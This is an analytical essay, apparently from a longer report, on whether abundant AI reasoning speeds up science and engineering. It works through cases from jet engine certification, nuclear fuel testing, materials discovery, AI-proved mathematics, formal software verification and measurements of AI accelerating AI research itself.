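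Potter says that making a working jet engine isn't especially hard. But airlines only want a new engine if it beats the existing ones, so it has to run hotter, at higher pressure or with newer materials, and engineers understand those conditions less well. Drug developers face a similar problem when they try to improve on old drugs that already work well.

GE's GE9X, the largest jet engine yet made, took about four and a half years to go from its first run to certification. The first complete engine ran in March 2016, and by August 2017 testing alone had cost more than $1 billion, according to *Sleeping Giant* (Pomerantz, 2017). In 2019 engineers found that some fixed vanes in the compressor were wearing badly, and the redesign delayed certification tests by several months. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the engine in September 2020, after just under 5,000 hours of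 running (Aviation Week, *GE9X Engine For Boeing 777X Earns FAA Certification*).

Eight engines shared those 5,000 hours, so each ran for an average of about 26 days in four and a half years. People spent most of that time building engines, fitting sensors, taking engines apart, working out what had gone wrong and making new parts, rather than waiting for a run to finish. AI could speed up some of this work, particularly the analysis and redesign, but it would still need a factory to make the parts.

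Nuclear fuel takes even longer to develop. *Intermediate energy proton irradiation* (2020) puts the time to design and introduce an improved fuel and its metal casing at 20 to 25 years, even for existing reactors. One experiment in a test reactor can cost millions of dollars and take up to a decade. The samples come out so radioactive that researchers may have to wait months or years to examine them.

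The US government has worked since 2002 on TRISO, a fuel made of tiny coated grains of uranium (*Two decades of DOE investment lays the foundation for TRISO-fueled reactors*, Nuclear News, 2020). One test lasted about 40 months, from June 2010 to October 2013, but gave the fuel only about 18 months' worth of full power. Over half of the wait was therefore due to how the reactor operated rather than how fuel ages.

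Some researchers hope to cut the first stages of approving a nuclear fuel from more than 20 years to between five and seven. A key part of the effort, according to *Role of Accelerated Burnup Irradiation Testing in Support of Accelerated Fuel Qualification* (Nelson, Adorno Lopes and colleagues, 2026), is to use up the fuel faster than a power station would. Miller, Johnson and colleagues (2026) combine machine learning, old test results and simulations of atoms to decide which full-scale tests are worth running. Both approaches use thinking to shorten testing. But as in drug development, a faster test may predict real use less well, because some damage depends on how long the fuel has been hot, and fuel stays in a power station for years.

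Rocket engineers can sometimes learn from crashes. In August 2008 SpaceX lost its third Falcon 1 rocket because leftover thrust after engine shutdown pushed the first stage into the second. The thrust was too weak to notice in ground tests, where the surrounding air pressed back, but it mattered in near-vacuum. SpaceX lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation, and the next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later. A careful enough engineer could have predicted the fault from known physics, so the flight exposed a failure of thought. SpaceX could learn this way because nobody was on board.

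### Finding faults and proving safety

Some engineering tests reveal unexpected faults, while others show a regulator that a machine is safe. Better thinking can reduce the need for the first kind by predicting or avoiding faults. It does less to reduce the need for the second, because an engineer who is certain that an engine will survive a hailstorm must still convince the regulator.

The GE9X needed both. GE Aerospace's *Test Early, Test Often* (2023) describes engineers blasting the engine with dust, torrents of water and grapefruit-sized balls of ice. By then it had run for more than 12,000 hours, more than any earlier GE airliner engine before entering service. Yet in February 2026, over five years after certification, GE disclosed a possible durability problem with a seal between the front and rear of the engine. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing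 777X entry* reports that GE has redesigned the seal and says it has "a huge degree of confidence" in it, but the new part still needs its own FAA certification.

Even 12,000 hours can't prove much statistically. For aircraft with two engines that fly up to three hours from the nearest airport, the FAA's benchmark is about one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours. By the rule used earlier for drug side effects, the highest plausible risk after n hours without a failure is 3/n. So:

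hours needed to show one shutdown per 50,000 hours = 3 × 50,000 = 150,000

hours without a shutdown in 12,000 hours of tests would show = one per 4,000

Regulators fill the gap with calculations, tests under deliberately harsh conditions and experience with similar engines. Even in one of the most cautious industries, reasoning already replaces most of the testing that would be needed if regulators relied on statistics alone. Better models could replace more of it, but regulators have to see the models' predictions come true before trusting them, which is easier for a slightly improved engine than for a completely new one.

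### New materials

Many of these machines depend on new materials, and AI has made it very easy to propose them. In November 2023 Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME, a system that predicts which crystals are stable (won't break down into other compounds). Researchers already knew of about 48,000 stable crystals, and GNoME predicted another 381,000. Its hit rate was above 80% when it proposed full crystal structures, compared with about 1% in earlier work.

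But a "hit" here was a crystal that was also stable according to density functional theory, the approximate method described earlier. A crystal could count as a hit without being useful or ever having been made. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted crystals contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which would rule them out for almost any product.

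The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was meant to help make predicted materials. Its robots mix powders, heat them and identify the products with X-rays, while software chooses the recipes. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's stable crystals, but a thousand would need less than four months, so this delay can be removed by paying for more laboratories.

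In 2024, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had made no new materials. The predictions assumed that each element has its own fixed places in the crystal. Different elements often share the same places, however, and about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The A-Lab's developers defended it as a demonstration of what a laboratory could do without people, but accepted that an expert could analyse the X-ray results better.

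This case doesn't fully support either side. The robots ran plenty of experiments, which critics of thinkism say science needs, but the mistakes were in interpreting the results. The human experts found them using the same X-ray data. More capable software might have avoided them without more experiments, though someone would still have had to find out whether any of the compounds was useful.

Investment has since moved towards laboratories. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead GNoME, co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025 to combine AI with automated experiments. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. The approach already works for some standardised experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for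 making proteins without living cells. An automated laboratory ran them in six rounds, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%.

A jet engine part takes much longer to develop, because its material has to survive years of heat and engineers have to learn to manufacture it. GE's engineers worked for decades on the technologies in the GE9X, including ceramic composites, which stay strong at temperatures that soften metal. They first used one type of composite part in an earlier engine, learned to make it in quantity, and then put five types in the GE9X.

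### Skills that nobody has written down

Some of what manufacturers learn this way is tacit knowledge. Smith's example on Noahpinion is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says no one knows how Zeiss does it, not even people at Zeiss, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. He argues that if a blueprint or a few former employees could reveal the method, China would already have stolen or bought it.

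That argument is suggestive, but China could lack such mirrors for other reasons, such as not having specialised measuring machines. Lasers provide better evidence. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using only published descriptions. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

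An AI system that has read every paper would therefore still lack some of what it needs. Smith suggests it could get the rest from sensors. A company that refines rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do, and put more sensors around the plant. AI would look for patterns and suggest small changes. Many would fail, but the company would keep the ones that worked and try again.

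In his example, American refiners wear the sensors. He doesn't mention the difficulty that the skill belongs to Chinese refiners, who have had four decades of practice. Recordings from an American plant can't contain tricks that nobody there knows, so the AI would have to rediscover them by trial and error. That could go quickly in a chemical plant where each batch gives a measurable result, but much more slowly where each product takes months to make. Recording would help more inside a company like Zeiss, which could train new staff faster or open a second factory, but Zeiss has good reason to keep the recordings to itself.

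### When the manual is wrong

In *Intelligence is not Enough*, the engineer Bryan Cantrill (2023) draws a broader conclusion from building computers. He co-founded Oxide, which designs its own servers, and describes several faults that could have put the company out of business. In one, the main processor restarted every 1.25 seconds, although the manufacturer's testing tool showed that the processor's power supply was excellent. After weeks of what he calls almost blind experiments, the team found that the chip controlling the voltage set it correctly but never sent the message confirming this, so the processor restarted.

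In another, a network card worked only some of the time because it needed two reset signals instead of one. Old start-up software on other computers had been sending both for many years, but Oxide had deliberately left that software out.

Cantrill says a superintelligence would never have suggested some of the fixes, because they shouldn't have worked according to the documentation. He credits the team's resilience, teamwork, curiosity and optimism, and concludes that AI can help engineers but can't do engineering by itself.

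The claim about documentation seems wrong, because a good reasoner treats a manual as evidence rather than fact. Suppose a manual has a serious mistake one time in fifty, and a board built to a correct manual still fails for some hidden reason one time in a thousand. If a board built to the manual fails, the odds are about 20 to 1 that the manual is wrong. The engineers would still have to experiment to find out which line is wrong. But a better reasoner would start doubting the manual sooner, and an AI system that knew the old start-up software might have suggested the second reset on the first day.

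In the worst of these cases, finding the cause took weeks and the fix was small. In another, the team worked out in about 80 minutes that a supplier had loaded the wrong component, but correcting 1,200 cards took 96 hours. Faster thinking would have saved almost no time there. In the other cases it could have saved most of the time, if the thinker could also connect wires and swap parts. Cantrill also asks for resilience and curiosity, and a system that keeps trying new experiments for weeks without getting discouraged has most of that, whatever one calls it.

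### Sorting the delays

Duraisamy's five kinds of bottleneck are a useful way to compare these cases:

| Bottleneck | Example | Could AI relieve it, in his view? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep intelligence | Inventing a new design for the plutonium bomb | Largely |
| Routine labour | Cleaning test data | Largely |
| Experiments and data | Years of testing reactor fuel | Partly |
| Infrastructure and capital | Building Oak Ridge | Hardly |
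| Verification and regulation | Certifying the redesigned engine seal | Partly |

He adds a difficulty from his own field, turbulence. AI learns best when it can easily check whether an answer is right, but turbulence researchers don't always agree on what would count as progress. AI might therefore struggle even with some of the work in the first row.

The scheme is weakest where one row affects another, as Duraisamy acknowledges. For example, the Wrights' wind tunnel was an idea that made experiments faster, and Oppenheimer's proposal would have made several bombs from the uranium meant for one. Boeing's engineers needed far fewer wind tunnel tests once they could compute airflow. Duraisamy's guess of 30% for commercial aviation leaves out such gains.

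The guess also combines the time it takes to develop a new aircraft with the time it takes airlines to adopt it. He lists retraining pilots and replacing fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars among the obstacles to faster progress in aviation, but airlines do both after engineers have developed the aircraft. 30% may well be too low for the time until the aircraft is ready to sell, but it could still be about right for the time until most passengers are flying in one.

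## What has happened where ideas became cheap?

If the critics are right about what holds research back, a large increase in the supply of thinking should transform fields that lack only that, and make much less difference in fields limited by experiments, money or permission. In 2025 and 2026 AI made cognitive labour cheap enough to test this, but only partially, because AI improved more in some fields than in others. Developers can train a system most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the fields that least need experiments also got the best AI. If a laboratory science still moves slowly, weaker AI may be part of the reason.

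### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and counts those that people or machines have resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the entire 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The annual rate rose from less than one to 64.

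Counting mentions is a sensible method because it draws on what many mathematicians wrote rather than on one person's view of what matters. But it favours famous problems, and it gives a solution that opens up a new field the same weight as one that leads nowhere. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So most of the AI results there did not come from disproving false conjectures, which can be easier than proving true ones.

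The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the primes are spaced. It states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis, which lowers the limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, the limit falls from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

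OpenAI's October proof was part of a much larger release, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed a few days later. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried.

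Drug developers have almost the same success rate, since 6.7% of the programmes that start human trials end in approval. The difference lies in what a failure costs. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, then:

expected computing time per full solution = 3 hours / 0.059 = 51 hours

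The result on the Riemann hypothesis probably took far more, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it. Even so, a mathematician with such a system can tolerate 16 failures in 17 attempts, while a drug company with that failure rate spends years and hundreds of millions of dollars on its failures.

Intelligence was plainly the bottleneck here. Mathematicians got no new instruments, new data or faster approvals in 2026. Computing is how a machine thinks, and each problem took only a few hundred dollars' worth, so computing power was not a separate, scarce input. It also now seems more likely that the Soviet émigrés didn't raise the total output of American mathematics because there were too few university posts, rather than because adding talent had little effect.

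Many of the necessary ideas had already been published. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he borrowed from one branch of mathematics and used in a paper on curvature. OpenAI's model used the trick and later papers that built on it to solve two problems he considered as far apart as they could be. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people extract only part of what their existing knowledge contains.

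Mathematics may next run short of good questions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that AI was using up fruitful open problems faster than people could replace them. Anyone can pose endless new problems, such as finding some remote digit of pi, but answering most of them would teach nobody anything. AI might help to pose better ones, since that also takes thinking, but no computer can check whether a question will turn out to be fruitful.

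The burst of proofs hasn't yet changed much outside mathematics either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. He does expect practical uses once mathematicians understand the new ideas or leave that work to AI too. Mathematics has always taken time to reach technology, so two months is too early to judge.

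### Checking proofs and software

Producing proofs quickly would help less if people still had to read them all. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check every step, but someone first has to write out each step in far more detail than mathematicians normally do. Claude did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, using methods that mathematicians had been developing for years.

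Of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days the company had withdrawn three proofs from the release and repaired 14 others. Even with a Lean proof, people have to confirm that the theorem Lean checked is the one they meant, though this can be quick. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement of its theorem takes nine lines.

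Programmers can prove things about software in the same way, but until recently this was usually too expensive. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make such proofs cheap. He pointed out that an AI system's mistakes do little harm in this work because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the system tries again.

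Ten months later, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). They started from tests that the libraries' developers had already written, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Software turned each test into a theorem that the test program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program checked it. When Claude found a real bug, it corrected the library and proved the theorem for the new version. The project covered 239 tests and uncovered hundreds of bugs.

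The weakness is in the theorems. *Pre-QED*, a 2026 paper by Lim, Tu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, illustrates this with a library that reads a file in pieces. The developers' test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. Claude could prove that this never crashes, and the proof is correct, but it covers only programs that read once. If another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then asks for 40 more, only 24 are left. The library compares the request with the size of the whole file, allows it, and reads 16 bytes of memory that it should never touch.

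Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from "how to prove" to "what to prove", and show that AI can help with that too. Their AI agents studied each library's code and documentation, worked out the permitted ways to use it, and wrote a broader test. The team checked the results by hand and released tests for 29 libraries. Proofs for these tests will be harder to write because they have to cover any number of calls in any permitted order.

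### Ideas that somebody has to carry out

Most research ideas can't be checked by software the way a formal proof can. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Stanford computer scientists Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 experts to write one idea each for an experiment on language models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. They rewrote all the ideas in one style so that reviewers couldn't tell which came from the AI. Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews, and on average they rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

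The follow-up asked whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. These are the average scores out of 10 for the 43 ideas:

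| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas went from ahead to behind on every measure once the experiments were done. With only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI scores almost certainly isn't. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, along with missing comparisons and high running costs they had overlooked. In six projects the AI had proposed recruiting people to judge the output, and the researchers replaced these human judges with a cheaper automatic test. Leaving out those six projects doesn't change the result.

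The way the AI ideas were chosen may explain some of the fall. Claude generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were not near-duplicates, and either Claude or one of the researchers picked the best of those. The experts wrote only one idea each. Picking the most impressive proposal out of 200 could go wrong in the same way as screening thousands of compounds with a poor test. In the follow-up, Si and colleagues found that most scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards, so even expert reviewers were a poor test.

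The study used AI from 2024, and its ideas were only about how to word instructions for language models, so the scores are poor evidence of how good AI's ideas are now. The weak correlation is more worrying because it concerns human experts, who have not changed. At the pace of the follow-up, carrying out all 200 ideas on a single topic would have taken about ten person-years. AI agents could now do much of that work because these experiments need only a computer, but nobody can test 200 ideas about ageing that way.

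### Choosing what to test and what to read

DeBardeleben calls this kind of change a "scarcity inversion". Once reasoning is abundant, he expects four other things to limit science: choosing good questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and finding an institution that will take responsibility for acting on it. He imagines a search for a material that survives extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The laboratory can afford to make six and has instrument time to measure two. Proposing 100,000 compositions would not let it measure a third, but choosing the right two could still decide whether the project succeeds.

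AI systems are not yet reliable at such choices. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, while people would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance and one below it. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best of these results barely differs from chance.

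Models good enough to solve famous mathematical problems did no better on this test than their predecessors. But the test measures agreement with experts before anyone has done the research, and the Stanford follow-up suggests that such opinions predict results only weakly. A model with excellent judgement could therefore score badly. A better test would compare the model's choices with the results after somebody had carried out both proposals.

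Other work points to the same difficulty. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Charles O'Neill, Tirthankar Ghosal and colleagues in which an AI judge rated a model's hypotheses as more feasible but less novel after the model was trained on scientific papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers of papers focus on technical correctness and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. When Google tested its Co-Scientist system on biomedical problems, human experts still chose which of its hypotheses to try in the laboratory.

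Papers have become easier to write, which has also made readers' attention scarcer. Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post most new papers on the website arXiv, whose moderators screen them first. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October the site limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls this a stopgap and reports a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

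A cap like this is a crude way to save moderators' time, because it treats a major discovery and a thin paper alike. Under it, one person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 papers from October. Economists have long tracked research output by counting papers and patents, but the doubling is a warning that paper counts are much less informative when a machine can write a paper in an afternoon.

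### A new enzyme system in 21 hours

The evidence from biology is mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours in total, and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The agents could work so fast because biologists had already collected and sequenced the DNA, much as they had already measured the protein structures AlphaFold learned from.

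The discovery soon led to a dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

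If the agents found the system independently, the case resembles many past simultaneous discoveries. People had already reached the same result without 950 agents, so AI saved labour but may not have made the discovery happen sooner. If people steered the agents towards the system, the case is weaker evidence that AI can choose where to look.

In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. To find out, biologists have to make them and test them on DNA and in living cells. With CRISPR, it took seven years to get from the first clue about its function to a usable tool. The work may go faster this time, because biologists now know much more about such systems and AI can suggest which experiments to try first. But it can't be finished in 21 hours, as the database search was, if the cells take weeks to grow.

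## Does AI research face the same limit?

AI research matters more than any other field to forecasts of an intelligence explosion because, unlike a better drug, a better AI system can help develop its own successor. If this loop runs fast enough, cognitive labour could become enormously abundant even while progress in medicine and aviation stays slow. Kelly objected that AI research needs experiments too.

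AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow and can often test a new training method on a small model within days. But these tests need expensive chips, and training a leading model can occupy thousands of them for months. Computing power is therefore the input most likely to run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI companies often spend a large part of their computing power on experiments.

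The dispute is mainly about a "software-only" explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms while the stock of chips stays the same. An explosion that needed more chips would be slowed by the time it takes to manufacture them.

### Can better ideas replace chips?

Sceptics say that a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas. Optimists reply that better researchers would choose experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones early. This reply applies the earlier argument about hit rates and shorter tests to computer experiments.

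Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter by estimating the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. They looked at how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, then:

compute per researcher = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

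If the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use 1.4 times as much compute per researcher with an elasticity σ of 0.5, and six times as much with an elasticity of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute as the raw number of calculations, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace compute. They then measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

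The two estimates conflict because leading models grew so quickly. A single calculation became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests that compute can easily replace labor. But the number of calculations in a near-frontier experiment grew even faster, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Measured this way, the same rise in spending suggests that companies can't easily replace experiments with labor.

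Neither estimate is solid. Companies rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The raw-compute estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. An elasticity below 1 implies a cap on research speed, but if thinking is half of research costs, an elasticity of 0.89 puts that cap at more than 300 times the original speed.

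The better measure depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-scale result, the chips needed for one large training run can run a thousand tests instead. Whitfill and Wu treat the amount researchers can learn from small experiments as fixed. An AI system that got better at extrapolating from small models would increase it, loosening the limit without any new chips.

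In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software-only explosion unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They find this exception implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI. But they use "explosion" to mean growth that keeps accelerating, so a cap could still allow one large jump in speed.

### Three years of progress in one

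Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, doubts that limited compute would stop an intelligence explosion early. In a 2025 essay he argued that the largest training runs had grown so fast that companies could not run more experiments near that scale than before, yet algorithms kept improving at the same pace. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, he reasoned, progress should have slowed. The argument is reasonable, but companies also hired many more researchers and ran far more small experiments in that period, which could have hidden a slowdown.

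Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled how large a software-only explosion would be. They estimated a roughly 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These years of progress are measured at the recent rate from chips and software combined, although only software improves in the model.

The figure assumes that AI systems can already do all the research at a leading company. It then depends on three uncertain quantities:

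- The initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden guess that full automation would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast.
- The returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.
- The distance to the limit, meaning how much software can improve before no better algorithm exists.

The returns matter so much because better software lets the same chips do more research. If research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, then:

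time for each doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, near the middle of the estimated range, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates until software nears its limit. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so progress slows and the explosion ends.

The 60% therefore comes from putting judgements about plausible ranges through a model. A shortage of experimental compute could enter that model only as a smaller initial speed-up or lower returns, and someone who believes that thinking and experiments are strong complements would choose lower numbers for both. Other forecasters were less confident. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and people with exceptional forecasting records to suppose that AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. Even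 then, their median probabilities of a threefold acceleration were 20.5% and 18%, respectively.

### Twice the progress at Anthropic

By late 2026, researchers had measurements as well as models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

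Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress probably requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Part of AI progress comes from using more training compute, which faster researchers don't supply. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that training compute grows 4.5 times a year, while better algorithms and improvements after initial training each contribute gains of about 3 times a year. Counted in doublings,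 these two kinds of software gains provide about 60% of progress. If the other 40% continues at its old rate, software must improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

Better software also takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, she gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

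If that is right, making researchers ten times as fast only doubled progress, even in a field that doesn't work with living tissue and has some of the best AI help. This is what the critics' middle claim predicts. But the tenfold figure comes largely from assuming that compute matters as much as labour, and self-reports are weak evidence for that figure. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

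The figures also can't show whether a cap lies ahead. With equal weights and a fixed amount of experimental compute, ten times the labour has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of software progress | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |

Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 is evidence against the top row, but it fits both an elasticity of 0.75, where the limit is eightfold, and an elasticity close to 1, where the limit is far higher.

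Experimental compute may not have stayed fixed, either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect, and AI's share of the acceleration would fall from 80% to 44%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out a contribution from the compute spent on experiments.

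Tadepalli infers this increase from Anthropic's incentives, but chips may have been too scarce or expensive for the company to add them so freely. However, one interview fits his account. In it, a researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis is the part of the assessment that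 bears most directly on whether compute limits AI research.

Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible.

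A small experiment avoids some of these problems by holding the task constant. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the newer model helps more, but only on a single task where success is measured by how fast the program runs.

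### Tasks, algorithms and compute

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These success rates don't measure how fast research advances. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. The results are also uneven across tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research needs every kind of task, and if so, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. In September OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, and reported that people still decided which ideas to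 pursue.

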